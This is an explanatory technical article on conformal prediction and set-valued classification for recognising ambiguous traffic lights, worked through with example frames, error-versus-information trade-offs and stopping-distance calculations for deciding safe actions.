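# Acting safely when a classifier returns several possible labels: the case of ambiguous traffic lights

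## How a classifier can return several labels for one traffic light

A traffic-light classifier is a program that takes a camera image of a signal and assigns it a label, in the simplest case red, amber or green. Most such programs return exactly one label per image, but a set-valued classifier may return several. The labels it returns for an image are called that image's prediction set. For example, the set {red, amber} means the classifier predicts that the light is either red or amber.

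The lit lamp in one image of a distant signal could be red or amber, and in another it could be red or green. The images are equally unclear, since each leaves two colours about equally plausible and rules out the third. Yet a car with room to stop can brake for the first light whichever colour it is. The second light is harder, because a driver brakes for red and carries on at green. Both sets contain two labels, so the car can't tell from a set's size whether it may act on it. It needs another way to decide when a set of labels is good enough to act on, and what to do when it isn't.

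### From the camera to the brake

A car that obeys traffic lights must find the lights in the image, work out which of them governs its lane, classify that light's state and choose an action. In *The ATLAS of Traffic Lights*, Polley, Polley and colleagues (2025) describe a system that does all four. They ran it for 230 minutes in an automated car in Karlsruhe, Germany, and the safety driver never had to override it.

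A neural network draws a box around every traffic light in the picture and, in the same pass, assigns each box to one of 25 classes. The classes combine a state (red, amber, green, or red and amber together) with a pictogram (a full circle or an arrow), and they also cover lights that are off. The team trained the network partly on ATLAS, its own dataset of 33,044 images taken with three cameras of different focal lengths.

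Determining which light governs the lane is a separate problem, and it is hard at a large junction. In Ulm University's *DriveU Traffic Light Dataset (DTLD)*, a collection of labelled street images, a light is relevant only if it applies to the vehicle's planned route. The Karlsruhe car has a detailed map showing the position of each light. Its software converts each box in the image into a line of sight, then pairs these lines with the mapped lights to minimize the total distance between them. *TLD-READY* (Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no map. The software matches the direction arrows painted on the road to the arrows on the lights, and it classified relevance correctly 96 percent of the time on the DriveU images.

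A mistake at this stage is dangerous because the car can see a colour clearly but take it from the wrong light, such as a green meant for the left-turn lane. A prediction set over colours doesn't protect against this, so we assume from here on that the car is looking at the right light.

The Karlsruhe system determines a light's state from several frames. For each mapped light, it stores the nine most recent detections, weights each by the network's confidence, reduces the weights to zero over three seconds, and picks the state with the largest total. This suppresses flicker but delays recognition, which came an average of 184 milliseconds after the signal changed.

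The planner, the software that chooses the car's action, then works from a single state. If the light is red, the car stops. If it is amber, the planner calculates whether the car can stop before the stop line. If so, the car stops; otherwise it drives through. If the state is unknown, the planner assumes red. A planner built this way cannot take "red or amber, but surely not green" as input, although that would be enough information to decide to stop when the car still can.

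### Why an image can support two colours

Much of the ambiguity comes from distance, because a faraway light covers only a few pixels. The ATLAS annotators began to label a light as soon as a person could make out its state, usually when it was two to four pixels wide. For the car's main camera, that is about 130 metres away. Most of the bounding boxes in ATLAS are four pixels wide. In the test images of the older Bosch Small Traffic Lights Dataset, the median width is 8.5 pixels, according to Heidelberg University's page on the dataset, and the lit lamp fills only part of the box.

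Objects can also hide part of a light, as they do in 2,088 of 13,486 cases in the Bosch test images, or about 15 percent. During the ten minutes of driving that the Karlsruhe team checked frame by frame, the system reported a wrong state twice, once when the light was behind a tree branch and once when it was behind a post. Both times the car was more than 120 metres away, and only one light governed the turn, so no second light could correct the reading. The team also added 2,776 rainy images to ATLAS because its earlier models had performed much worse in rain. Dataset Ninja, an online catalogue, lists other difficulties in a Chinese collection called S2TLD, including abrupt changes of exposure, flickering lamps, and round tail lights that resemble signals. A flickering lamp can look unlit in a single frame, which leaves the classifier no colour to read.

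In Germany, a light shows red and amber together as it changes from red to green, and the DriveU dataset has a separate class for this phase. The Bosch test labels are only red, amber, green and off, so a classifier trained on those four would have to give the phase a label that doesn't quite fit.

Red and amber are also close in hue, so a very simple classifier can report both. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorReasoning*, wrote a program to label the lights in a large driving dataset by counting pixels of each hue. A colour counts as present if at least ten pixels, and at least 0.5 percent of those examined, fall into its range. The red range runs from 0 to 25 and, because hue is circular, also from 160 to 180. Amber runs from 20 to 50 and green from 50 to 95. A bright lamp with hues between 20 and 25 therefore passes both the red and amber tests.

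The program's labels matched human labels for 97.81 percent of 11,318 lights, and it confused red with green in only 0.40 to 1.34 percent of cases, depending on the batch. But on two of the three batches it recognised only 42 and 59 percent of the amber lights. When the researchers loosened the amber threshold on the first of these, the share of amber lights recognised rose from 42 to 87 percent, but the program labelled so many red lights amber that only 6 percent of its amber labels were right, and overall agreement fell from 98.28 to 73.47 percent. They kept the strict threshold and had people label the amber lights by hand. A classifier that must name one colour will mislabel some lights near the boundary between red and amber wherever that boundary is set, but a set-valued classifier can report both colours for those lights.

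Detectors do not always do worst on amber, though. Polley and colleagues trained several detectors for *TLD-READY* and scored them on each colour using average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more lights of that colour with fewer false alarms. One detector, YOLOv7, scored as follows on four datasets.

| Dataset | Green | Red | Amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
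| LISA | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| HDTLR (Karlsruhe) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| DriveU | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The near-perfect row comes from a small test set in which the lights are close to the vehicle. Amber was the easiest colour on LISA. These figures count missed lights as well as miscoloured ones, so we can't tell from them how often red is mistaken for amber. The published ATLAS results are averages over all classes. The best detector scored 0.72, while the same design trained only on DriveU scored 0.53. Training data evidently matters a good deal, and it partly determines how uncertain a classifier is about a light.

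The pixel-counting program rarely confused red with green, but some other systems often do. *VLADriveBench* (2026) tests driving models that write out their reasoning before they act. At the steps where one of these models, ORION, mentioned a nearby red light, it named the right colour only 54.0 percent of the time and called the light green nearly half the time. Another model, Alpamayo v1.5, stayed above 80 percent accuracy at every distance measured. ORION's results aren't directly comparable with the pixel counter's, because that program started from pixels already known to belong to a traffic light, while ORION may sometimes have read the wrong light. Still, an engineer cannot assume that a classifier will confuse only neighbouring colours.

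### Scores, sets and coverage

The last step of most neural classifiers, called softmax, turns the network's raw outputs into one positive number per label. These numbers add up to 1, and engineers read them as probabilities. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, warn against assuming that these probabilities are accurate. A network can fit its training images too closely and give inflated numbers on new ones, so an amber probability of 0.42 may not mean that 42 in 100 lights with that score are amber.

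One way to get a set out of these numbers is to return every label whose probability reaches a chosen cutoff, so that the set grows only when the image is unclear. Always returning the two most probable labels would be easier, but Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey, *Set-valued classification*, that any fixed number is flawed because some images are clear and others aren't. A car that always received two labels would get {red, amber} even for a large, clean red light.

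The usual target is coverage, the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. The designer picks a miscoverage level, written α, which is the largest share of inputs for which the set may miss the true label. With α = 0.1 the requirement is

P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α = 0.9.

A set of all three colours would always include the true one but give the car no information about which colour is showing, so the designer also wants small sets.

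Each image in this framework has exactly one true label. Chzhen and colleagues stress this because multi-label classification also outputs sets, but its labels can all be true at once, as when a photograph contains both a dog and a bicycle. For a traffic light, the set {red, amber} means that one of the two labels is true and the classifier has not determined which, not that both lamps are lit. If the system must recognise the German red-with-amber phase, that phase needs its own label, and the classifier might then return {red, red-with-amber}.

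### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction is a method that finds the cutoff from data. It uses a calibration set, a collection of labelled examples held out from training. In the common version, split conformal prediction, the designer splits the labelled data in two, trains the classifier on one part and keeps the other for calibration. The procedure relies on a score for each pairing of an image with a label, where a high score means a poor match. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the label. With n calibration images, the steps are these:

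1. For each calibration image, compute the score of its true label. If the light is amber and the classifier gave amber 0.70, the score is 0.30.
2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new image, compute the score of every label and admit each label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

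Suppose the designer has 19 calibration images and chooses α = 0.1. Then (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 scores. If that score is 0.85, a label enters a new set when 1 minus its probability is at most 0.85, so its probability must be at least 0.15. A probability cutoff this low suggests a mediocre classifier, because it means the classifier gave the true colour a probability of 0.15 or less on the two worst calibration images. A better classifier would have produced lower scores, a lower threshold and smaller sets.

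If the new image and the 19 calibration images come independently from the same source, the new image's true-label score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all their scores are sorted (ignoring ties). The set misses the true label only if the new score exceeds the 18th calibration score, which puts it in 19th or 20th place. The chance of that is 2 in 20, the 10 percent that the designer allowed. This holds even if the classifier is poor or its probabilities aren't accurate. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove the result for any score function and any number of calibration images, and show that a slightly weaker assumption than independence is enough, namely that the order of the images carries no information.

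The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new image. With ten calibration images, a designer who took 90 percent of ten would use the ninth score, and the set would include the true label only 9 times in 11, or 82 percent of the time. The formula gives the tenth score instead. With fewer than nine images and α = 0.1, the required rank is longer than the list, so the set must include every label to guarantee 90 percent coverage. More images also lower the upper bound on coverage. If no scores are tied, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is between 90 and 95 percent for 19 images and between 90 and 90.2 percent for 500, roughly the number that Angelopoulos and Bates suggest. Coverage is an average over all images, both clear and unclear, so it is only limited evidence of safety.

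A set can also be empty. According to Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, this happens mostly when the classes are easy to tell apart and the coverage target is modest, because the cutoff is then higher than every label's probability for some images. This cannot happen in the example, because the cutoff is 0.15 and the largest of three probabilities that add up to 1 is always at least a third.

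### Three frames

Now apply the threshold of 0.85 to three invented frames.

| Frame | Red | Amber | Green | Scores, in the same order | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04, 0.97, 0.99 | {red} |
| B | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.45, 0.58, 0.97 | {red, amber} |
| C | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.48, 0.97, 0.55 | {red, green} |

A classifier that returned only its most probable label would report red for all three, so the planner could not tell the clear case from the doubtful ones, as it can with the sets. Real images produce the same pattern. In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025), a plain photograph of a fire got a one-label set at α = 0.1, while a traffic accident under fire-like lighting got both "Fire" and "TrafficCollision".

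The sets do not record the difference between B and C that matters on the road. Each has two labels, with red the more probable. Changing the score doesn't help much. Angelopoulos and Bates describe an alternative, adaptive prediction sets, which adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the label in question. It spreads coverage more evenly between easy and hard images, but on these frames it gives amber in B a score of 0.55 + 0.42 = 0.97 and green in C a score of 0.52 + 0.45 = 0.97. Both scores depend only on the probabilities, not on what the labels mean.

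The planner's action, however, can depend on which label it receives. Suppose the car is 100 metres from the stop line and travelling at 50 km/h, the urban limit in Germany. According to the figures Polley and colleagues give for the Karlsruhe car, a gentle deceleration of 1 metre per second squared stops it in 96 metres. In frame B, the planner brakes if the light is red, and also if it is amber, because the car can still stop in time. In frame C, it brakes if the light is red and drives on if it is green.

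## Fewer errors in exchange for less information

In frame B, the classifier gave red a probability of 0.55 and amber 0.42. If these probabilities are accurate, a classifier that reports only red will be wrong for about 45 of every 100 such lights. One that reports {red, amber} will be wrong for about 3, but even when it is right, the planner won't have a single colour to work from. Whether the second classifier is better depends on how we weigh errors against lost information.

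### Error rate and set size

The error rate is the probability that the prediction set misses the true label:

error rate = P(true label not in set) = 1 − coverage.

The expected set size is the average number of labels the classifier returns per image. Chzhen and colleagues use it to measure information, since a smaller set rules out more labels.

The error rate and the number of labels returned are each easy to reduce if the other doesn't matter. Returning all three colours for every light brings the error rate to zero, but *Classification Under Ambiguity* (Lorieul, Joly and Shasha, 2021) calls such a predictor "very accurate, but completely uninformative". A classifier that always returns one label can't avoid some errors. Even with the exact probabilities, it would be wrong about 45 percent of lights like the one in frame B. More training wouldn't help, because the image doesn't contain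 enough information to determine the colour.

Suppose the three frames from the previous section turn up equally often and their probabilities are accurate. Four simple rules then give these results.

| Rule | Frame A | Frame B | Frame C | Error rate | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable label | {red} | {red} | {red} | 32.3% | 1 |
| Every label with probability of at least 0.15 | {red} | {red, amber} | {red, green} | 3.3% | 1.67 |
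| Two most probable labels | {red, amber} | {red, amber} | {red, green} | 2.3% | 2 |
| All labels | all three | all three | all three | 0% | 3 |

Going from the first row to the second adds two labels across the three frames and removes nine tenths of the errors. The next step, adding amber to frame A, is less worthwhile because it lowers the error rate by only one percentage point. Lorieul and colleagues prove that, when the probabilities are known exactly, label sets of varying size never have a higher error rate than fixed-size sets with the same average size. In their experiments on real images, this also held for estimated probabilities.

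### Why one cutoff gives the smallest sets

The second rule in the table applies the same probability cutoff to every image. Sadinle and colleagues prove that a rule of this form has the smallest possible average set size for a given coverage.

The three frames, with three possible labels each, show why. Adding a label to its frame's set raises the average set size by 1/3 and coverage by 1/3 of that label's probability. Every label adds the same amount to the average size, but more probable labels add more coverage, so a designer who wants 90 percent coverage should add labels in order of probability. The three reds come first (0.96, 0.55 and 0.52) and give coverage of 67.7 percent. Green in frame C (0.45) brings it to 82.7 percent, and amber in frame B (0.42) to 96.7 percent. The four most probable labels fall short of 90 percent, so five is the minimum. Any cutoff above 0.03 and up to 0.42,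 such as the 0.15 in the table, selects these same five labels.

The general problem is to minimize the expected set size subject to an error rate of at most α. Call the cutoff t, and suppose that returning every label with probability at least t gives coverage of exactly 1 − α. Now take any rival rule with at least that much coverage. Wherever it differs from the cutoff rule, it either leaves out a label whose probability is at least t or adds one whose probability is below t. Averaged over images, this gives

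t × (labels added) ≥ coverage gained ≥ coverage lost ≥ t × (labels left out).

The rival must therefore add at least as many labels as it leaves out, so its sets can't be smaller on average. Sadinle and colleagues derive this result from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about statistical tests that similarly ranks options by their benefit relative to their drawback.

Lorieul and colleagues reach a cutoff by another route, which they take from earlier work. They put a price λ on every label returned, measured in errors, and minimize

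error rate + λ × expected set size.

Adding a label with probability p lowers the first term by p and raises the second by λ, so the label is worth adding when p is greater than λ. The cutoff therefore sets how many extra labels count as much as one error. A designer who sets it at 0.15 is implicitly treating one error as equal to about 6.7 extra labels.

The theorem assumes the true probabilities are known, but a real classifier only estimates them. Split conformal prediction can correct the coverage with a calibration set, but the predicted label sets may still be larger than necessary if the classifier ranks the labels badly.

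A second weakness remains even with perfect probabilities. The smallest label sets that reach a coverage target may often leave out a rare label when it is the correct one. Sadinle and colleagues give an example with two classes, one of which accounts for 95 percent of cases. The classifier uses a single measurement, which follows a bell curve in each class, with the two centres two standard deviations apart. For a total coverage of 99 percent, we calculate that the smallest sets still miss the rare class in about one in five of its cases. At traffic lights, amber is likely to be the neglected label, because it shows for only a few seconds in each cycle.

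Sadinle and colleagues address this by setting a separate cutoff for each label, so that each has its own guaranteed coverage. This requires enough calibration images of every label. As a compromise for datasets with many rare classes, *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (2026) proposes guaranteeing a weighted average of coverage across classes or groups of classes. A class can then count for more than its share of the images, but good coverage of one class can still hide poor coverage of another.

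### Refusing to answer

An older way to handle doubtful images is to let the classifier decline to label them. Chzhen and colleagues cite papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970 for this reject option, in which each refusal has a fixed penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a refusal. The average penalty for reporting the most probable label is 1 − p, where p is that label's probability, so the classifier should refuse whenever p is below 0.8. With these penalties, it would report red for frame A and refuse to label frames B and C.

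Sadinle and colleagues treat a refusal as returning every label, which makes the reject option a set-valued classifier that returns either one label or all of them. Chzhen and colleagues also allow a refusal to stand for the empty set. The two sets are equally uninformative to a planner, but the choice between them affects how errors are counted, because the full set always contains the true label and the empty set never does. From here on, we count a refusal as the full set.

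*Selective Classification of Sequential Data Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* argues that a classifier reading traffic signs for a vehicle should be able to refuse to give a label. When no label is clearly better than the alternatives, a wrong classification is much worse than none, so the classifier should assess the risk each time and accept or reject the result.

But when the classifier refuses to answer, the planner doesn't learn which labels the image ruled out. In frame B, the set {red, amber} rules out green, but after a refusal the planner has to prepare for a green light as well. Frames B and C also become indistinguishable again.

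The partial answer {red, amber} for frame B has a 3% chance of being wrong, because the light may be green. Refusing to answer avoids this small risk but gives up more information. Partial answers require at least three labels, because with only two, say "stop" and "go", the only set with more than one label is the full set, which is the same as refusing. They become more useful as the number of labels grows.

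### Ten thousand approaches

In a hypothetical example, a car approaches 10,000 traffic lights. A classifier that returns one label per light gets 9,800 right and 200 wrong. A set-valued classifier using the same probabilities returns one label for 9,200 lights and two labels for the other 800. It misses the true label 10 times, and we assume it returned a single label in all 10 cases.

| Outcome | One label each | Prediction sets |
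|---|---|---|
| One label, correct | 9,800 | 9,190 |
| One label, wrong | 200 | 10 |
| Two labels, one of them correct | 0 | 800 |

The error rate falls from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, while the average number of labels returned rises from 1 to 1.08. This looks like a twentyfold improvement with almost no loss of information.

Each set contains the most probable label, so a set with one label gives the same answer as the single-label classifier. The other 190 errors, which are no longer counted, must therefore all be among the 800 pairs. The single-label classifier was right on the remaining 610 approaches, and the car now has a vaguer answer for them. That is about three correct answers made vaguer for every error removed from the count.

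If the planner accepts only one colour and takes the more probable label from each pair, all 190 errors return. The sets put these errors in a group of 800 cases that carry a warning, but don't correct any of them.

That warning is useful because it shows where errors are likely. Previously, the planner had no way to tell which 200 of the 10,000 answers were wrong. Now nearly a quarter of the pairs mark an approach where a single label would have been wrong, and only one in 920 of the one-label answers is wrong, so an engineer can concentrate on the pairs. If the car can take an action that is safe for both labels, the error no longer matters in practice. If it can only guess, it may still act on the wrong label, even though the statistics no longer count an error. The 10 remaining errors are as dangerous as before, because the planner gets no warning about them.

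The reject option would replace the 800 pairs with refusals. It would also leave 10 errors, but the average set size would be 1.16, and the classifier would not rule out any colour for the planner in those 800 cases.

The average size is a poor summary of these results, because a classifier that returned one label 9,600 times and all three labels 400 times would also average 1.08. It would leave half as many cases unsettled, but in those cases the planner would have no information about the colour.

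### The question in rail and road engineering

Transport engineers care about trading information for fewer errors because their classifiers make too many errors. In *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?*, Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues (2022) examined one practical example from the railways and one from the car industry, and found that machine learning performed far below the level the safety objectives required in both.

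Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) explain in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* that main railway lines, such as high-speed routes, already show signals inside the cab, but that this equipment is too expensive for the whole network. Drivers on secondary lines therefore have to read the lights beside the track. A system that helped them would locate the light, validate the location and then recognise the class of signal. A prediction set over signal classes deals with uncertainty only in the last step.

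Alecu and colleagues describe and question five techniques for lowering the error rate: using several different models, monitoring, the reject option, conformal prediction, and temporal redundancy (using evidence from more than one moment). Judging by the ledger, a lower error rate doesn't mean the same thing for all of them. A second model adds a new reading of the evidence and a later frame adds new evidence, so either can correct a wrong answer. The Karlsruhe car's vote over nine detections relies on later frames doing this. The reject option and conformal prediction leave the evidence as it was and change how much the classifier commits to. An engineer who reports that conformal prediction cut the error rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent should report the 800 pairs in the same sentence, or readers will assume that the classifier got better at telling colours apart.

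More recent work gives both figures. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) sets a separate limit on average loss for each of three parts of an object detector. In one set of experiments, the limits were 2 percent for confidence, 5 percent for the position of the box and 5 percent for its class, and the results list the set sizes next to the losses. For position, a larger set means a larger box, which is more likely to contain the object but locates it less precisely. Many of the settings tested led to much larger sets, so a method can meet its error guarantee and still give much less information. *Sequential Conformal Risk Control for Safe Railway Signaling Detection* (Andéol and Masséna, 2025) uses a framework that covers the whole detection task to detect railway signals. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for the colours of road traffic lights,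 so there is no measured figure to compare with the invented 800.

### Scoring a set by its size

Researchers often want a single number to compare classifiers. A common choice, discounted accuracy, gives a set of s labels a score of 1/s if it contains the true label and 0 if it doesn't. A correct single label scores 1, a correct pair scores 0.5 and a set of all three colours scores 1/3.

The 1/s rule gives 0.5 to a pair that contains the true label, because anyone who receives the pair can toss a coin and be right half the time. The usual objection is that guessing is a gamble that scores 1 or 0, while reporting the pair scores a certain 0.5 and is open about the doubt. A person who dislikes risk should therefore value the pair at more than 0.5. Two popular variants give a correct pair 0.65 or 0.80 for this reason. Each fits a curve through its value for a pair, and these curves give a correct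 set of three labels 0.47 and 0.60 respectively.

Here are the ledger's scores, averaged over the 10,000 approaches.

| Policy | Errors | Average size | Pair earns 0.50 | Pair earns 0.65 | Pair earns 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 200 | 1.00 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Prediction sets | 10 | 1.08 | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.983 |
| Refusals instead of pairs | 10 | 1.16 | 0.946 | 0.956 | 0.967 |
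| All three labels each | 0 | 3.00 | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.600 |

The classifier with 200 errors ranks higher under the first two scores and lower under the third. The ranking changes when a correct pair earns 0.7625, and nothing about traffic lights determines whether a correct pair should earn more or less than that.

A different formula has the same problem. Chzhen and colleagues list the F-score, which comes from information retrieval and combines the two quantities as

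(1 + β²)(1 − error rate) / (β² + expected set size).

The designer chooses β, and a higher value makes set size matter less. The single labels score higher than the sets when β = 1 (0.980 versus 0.961), but the sets score higher when β = 2 (0.983 versus 0.980).

All of these scores also treat every pair alike. Suppose one classifier returns 700 {red, amber} pairs and 100 {red, green} pairs, and another returns 100 {red, amber} and 700 {red, green}. Their error rates, average sizes and scores are identical in every column. But a car with room to stop should brake for both red and amber, so the second classifier would leave it undecided between braking and driving on seven times as often. The scores also weight all errors equally. Reporting green for a red light counts the same as reporting red for a green light, though the first error may send a car across a junction in front of traffic and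 the second makes it stop unnecessarily.

### Keeping the two costs apart

Set size is sometimes a sensible measure of cost. Lorieul and colleagues mention a medical setting in which each possible diagnosis may need its own specialized tests, so two candidates cost roughly twice as much to check as one. A second label in a traffic-light set has no such predictable effect, since it may or may not change what the car should do. The car also has less time to resolve the ambiguity. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* describes sets with several labels as particularly valuable for experts to examine further, as with a landslide that also resembled a construction site or earthquake damage. An expert can study a photograph for as long as necessary, while a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres every second it spends deciding.

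A combined score also lets greater precision offset errors. Under 1/s, each error loses one point and each correct pair loses half a point. The set-valued classifier in the ledger, with 10 errors and 800 pairs, scores the same as one with 210 errors and 400 pairs. The two are not equivalent for safety, because the second has 21 times as many cases in which the planner acts on a false colour without any warning.

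Sadinle and colleagues object to combined measures for a related reason. The weights, such as the penalty for a refusal, lack a direct practical meaning and may be hard for practitioners to choose. The researchers instead fix the error rate first and then make the sets as small as possible.

Fixing the error rate α still trades errors against information, because every choice of α leads to some cutoff, and that cutoff is the penalty λ for an extra label. A designer should check the implied penalty before settling on α. But the error rate is easier to defend than the penalty, because an engineer can count errors in a test and compare the rate with the failure rate that a regulator allows. There is no comparable test of whether a correct pair should score 0.65 or 0.80. Chzhen and colleagues consider no formulation best for every purpose. A single score may be fine for ranking photo classifiers,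 but for a car, the case for reporting errors and imprecision separately is stronger.

Even then, the number of pairs only roughly measures how much harm imprecision does on the road. A more useful count would separate the 800 pairs into those where the right action is the same under either label, as in frame B, and those where it differs, as in frame C. Which group a pair belongs to depends on the car's speed and its distance from the stop line as well as on the labels.

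## When several labels allow the same safe action

At 50 km/h, a car 60 metres from the stop line can brake comfortably for a light that is either red or amber. At 25 metres, it may have to choose between braking hard, in case the light is red, and driving through, in case it is amber. The prediction set is {red, amber} at both distances, but it is enough to determine what the car should do only at 60 metres.

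To check whether one action is safe for every label in a set, an engineer has to know which actions are safe for each label. A(y) denotes the actions that are safe if the true label is y, given the car's speed and distance. The classifier supplies the labels, while A(y) comes from traffic law and the physics of braking.

*Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) summarises the law on non-flashing lights in Europe. Under the Vienna Convention, a 1968 treaty that underlies the traffic rules of most of continental Europe, a vehicle may not pass the stop line on red, or on red and amber together. It must stop on amber unless it can't do so safely. On green it may proceed if it can clear the junction before the lights next change. British law is similar. Because green permits driving on but doesn't require it, stopping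 can be a safe action under all three colours.

### Three tests for a prediction set

An engineer who claims that the labels in a prediction set C agree could mean any of three things:

- **Same best action.** The best action is the same for every label in C.
- **Common safe action.** At least one action is safe for every label in C. In other words, the intersection of the sets A(y), taken over every y in C, is not empty.
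- **Tolerable loss.** At least one action has an acceptable cost under every label in C. If L(a, y) is the cost of action a when the true label is y, and τ is the highest acceptable cost, then some action a satisfies L(a, y) ≤ τ for every y in C.

Here are the verdicts for a car travelling at 50 km/h, 60 metres from the line, with nobody close behind.

| Prediction set | Same best action? | Common safe action? | Tolerable loss? |
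|---|---|---|---|
| {red, amber} | Yes, stop | Yes, stop | Yes, stop |
| {red, green} | No: stop for red, drive on for green | Yes, stop | Only if a needless stop is tolerable |
| {amber, green} | No: stop for amber, drive on for green | Yes, stop | Only if a needless stop is tolerable |

The set {red, green} is a conflicting set because its labels call for different actions, but stopping is safe under both. If the light turns out to be green, braking at 3 m/s² and pulling away immediately at 2 m/s² delays the car by about six seconds and holds up the traffic behind.

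Whether that delay matters depends on the loss table. Suppose running a red light has a loss of 1,000 and a needless stop has a loss of 1. With τ = 5, {red, green} passes the tolerable-loss test, because the loss from stopping is never more than 1. With τ = 0.5 it fails, even though stopping is safe. The common-safe-action test is the special case in which every safe action has a loss of 0, every unsafe one has a loss of 1, and τ is below 1. The tolerable-loss test uses an action's worst loss over the labels in the set. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) also uses this worst-case loss to choose between actions.

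A common safe action is enough for safety. But an engineer should also count the label sets that have a common safe action and no common best action, because in those cases the car may be losing time unnecessarily.

*Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2021), which deals partly with traffic signs, describes a stricter system that uses a set directly in its final decision only if the set has exactly one label. The system keeps querying its sensors until it gets such a set, and it decides only after a chosen number of identical predictions in a row. This protects against early mistakes, when the sign is far away and blurred. With {red, amber} at 60 metres, though, the car would wait for a single label it doesn't need, since both labels allow the same safe action.

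### From coverage to safe actions

If the car always takes an action that is safe for every label in its prediction set, the action is safe whenever the set contains the true label. A coverage guarantee, which says that the set contains the true label with at least a given probability, therefore also guarantees that the action is safe with at least that probability.

1. If Y is in C, then a is in A(Y), because a is safe for every label in C.
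2. So a can be unsafe only when Y is not in C.
3. An event that happens only when a second event happens can't be more probable than the second event.

Therefore

P(unsafe action) ≤ P(Y not in C) ≤ α.

A set of two labels that share a safe action gives the same protection as a set of one, because the proof doesn't depend on the size of the set or on which label is most probable.

The true probability is often lower than α, because an action can be safe even when the set has missed the true label. Exactly,

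P(unsafe action) = P(Y not in C) × P(a is unsafe, given that Y is not in C).

In the three invented frames from earlier, the sets are {red}, {red, amber} and {red, green}, and the car is 100 metres from the line. If the probabilities are accurate, these sets miss the true colour 3.3 percent of the time. The probability of an unsafe action is still zero, because the car stops each time and stopping is safe whatever the true colour.

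If stopping is safe under every colour and the car stops unless its set is {green}, it acts unsafely only when the set is {green} and the light is not green. An engineer with limited time for testing should therefore look first at lights for which the classifier returned only green. A car that stopped at every light would never act unsafely, so a bound on the probability of an unsafe action is of little use unless the engineer also reports the number of needless stops.

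The bound is also an average over all approaches, so every miss could fall on lights of one colour. If α is 1 percent and 40 percent of lights are red, the bound allows an unsafe action at up to 2.5 percent of red lights. If 5 percent of lights are amber, it allows one at up to 20 percent of amber lights. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which is about clinical decisions from images, addresses this by requiring both coverage and a separate limit on the probability of a harmful action among severe cases. The equivalent for a car would be a limit on how often it drives on when the light is red.

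The bound also does not limit how bad an unsafe action is. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) includes a toy driving experiment with a rule that considers only the labels inside the set. The rule's losses began to rise once α passed about 0.03.

A lower α tightens the bound but enlarges the prediction sets, and each added label can only remove actions from the intersection. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues measured this effect in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), using a simulated robot that stood in for an aircraft following the centreline of a taxiway. A neural network used camera images to estimate which of 15 combinations of sideways position and heading applied to the robot. A filter then allowed each action (straight, left or right) only if it was safe for every combination in the prediction set. If no action passed, the robot was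 stuck and the run ended.

The researchers tested coverage levels of 95, 99 and 99.5 percent. Higher coverage made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway but more likely to get stuck. At 95 percent it rarely got stuck and completed its run more often than a robot whose filter relied on a single estimate, but at the higher levels it completed fewer runs. Some of the apparent safety gain at those levels came from the stuck runs, since a stopped robot can't leave the taxiway.

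The inequality depends on real coverage being as high as estimated from the calibration data. In a follow-up, *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) point out that a new controller can undermine this by taking the vehicle into situations that differ from those in the data.

### The same set at 60 metres and at 25

The distance a car needs to stop is

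speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration).

At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), with a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 3 m/s², the stopping distance is 13.9 + 32.1 = 46 metres. A car 60 metres away can stop for red or amber with 14 metres to spare.

At 25 metres, the car has only 11 metres left to stop in after it reacts, so it would have to brake at 8.7 m/s², close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. It must try to stop if the light is red, but the law allows it to drive on through an amber light if it can't stop safely. On a dry, empty road, braking hard may still be safe under both labels, so the labels in {red, amber} would still share a safe action. They probably wouldn't on a wet road or with a car close behind.

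The car behind can determine whether stopping is safe. Suppose it is also travelling at 50 km/h, follows at 8 metres and takes 1 second to react. If the front car brakes at 3 m/s², the car behind can avoid a collision by braking at 3.7 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8.7 m/s², the car behind would have to brake more than twice as hard as its tyres allow. So stopping for {red, green} is reasonable at 60 metres, but at 25 metres it may cause a crash if the light is green.

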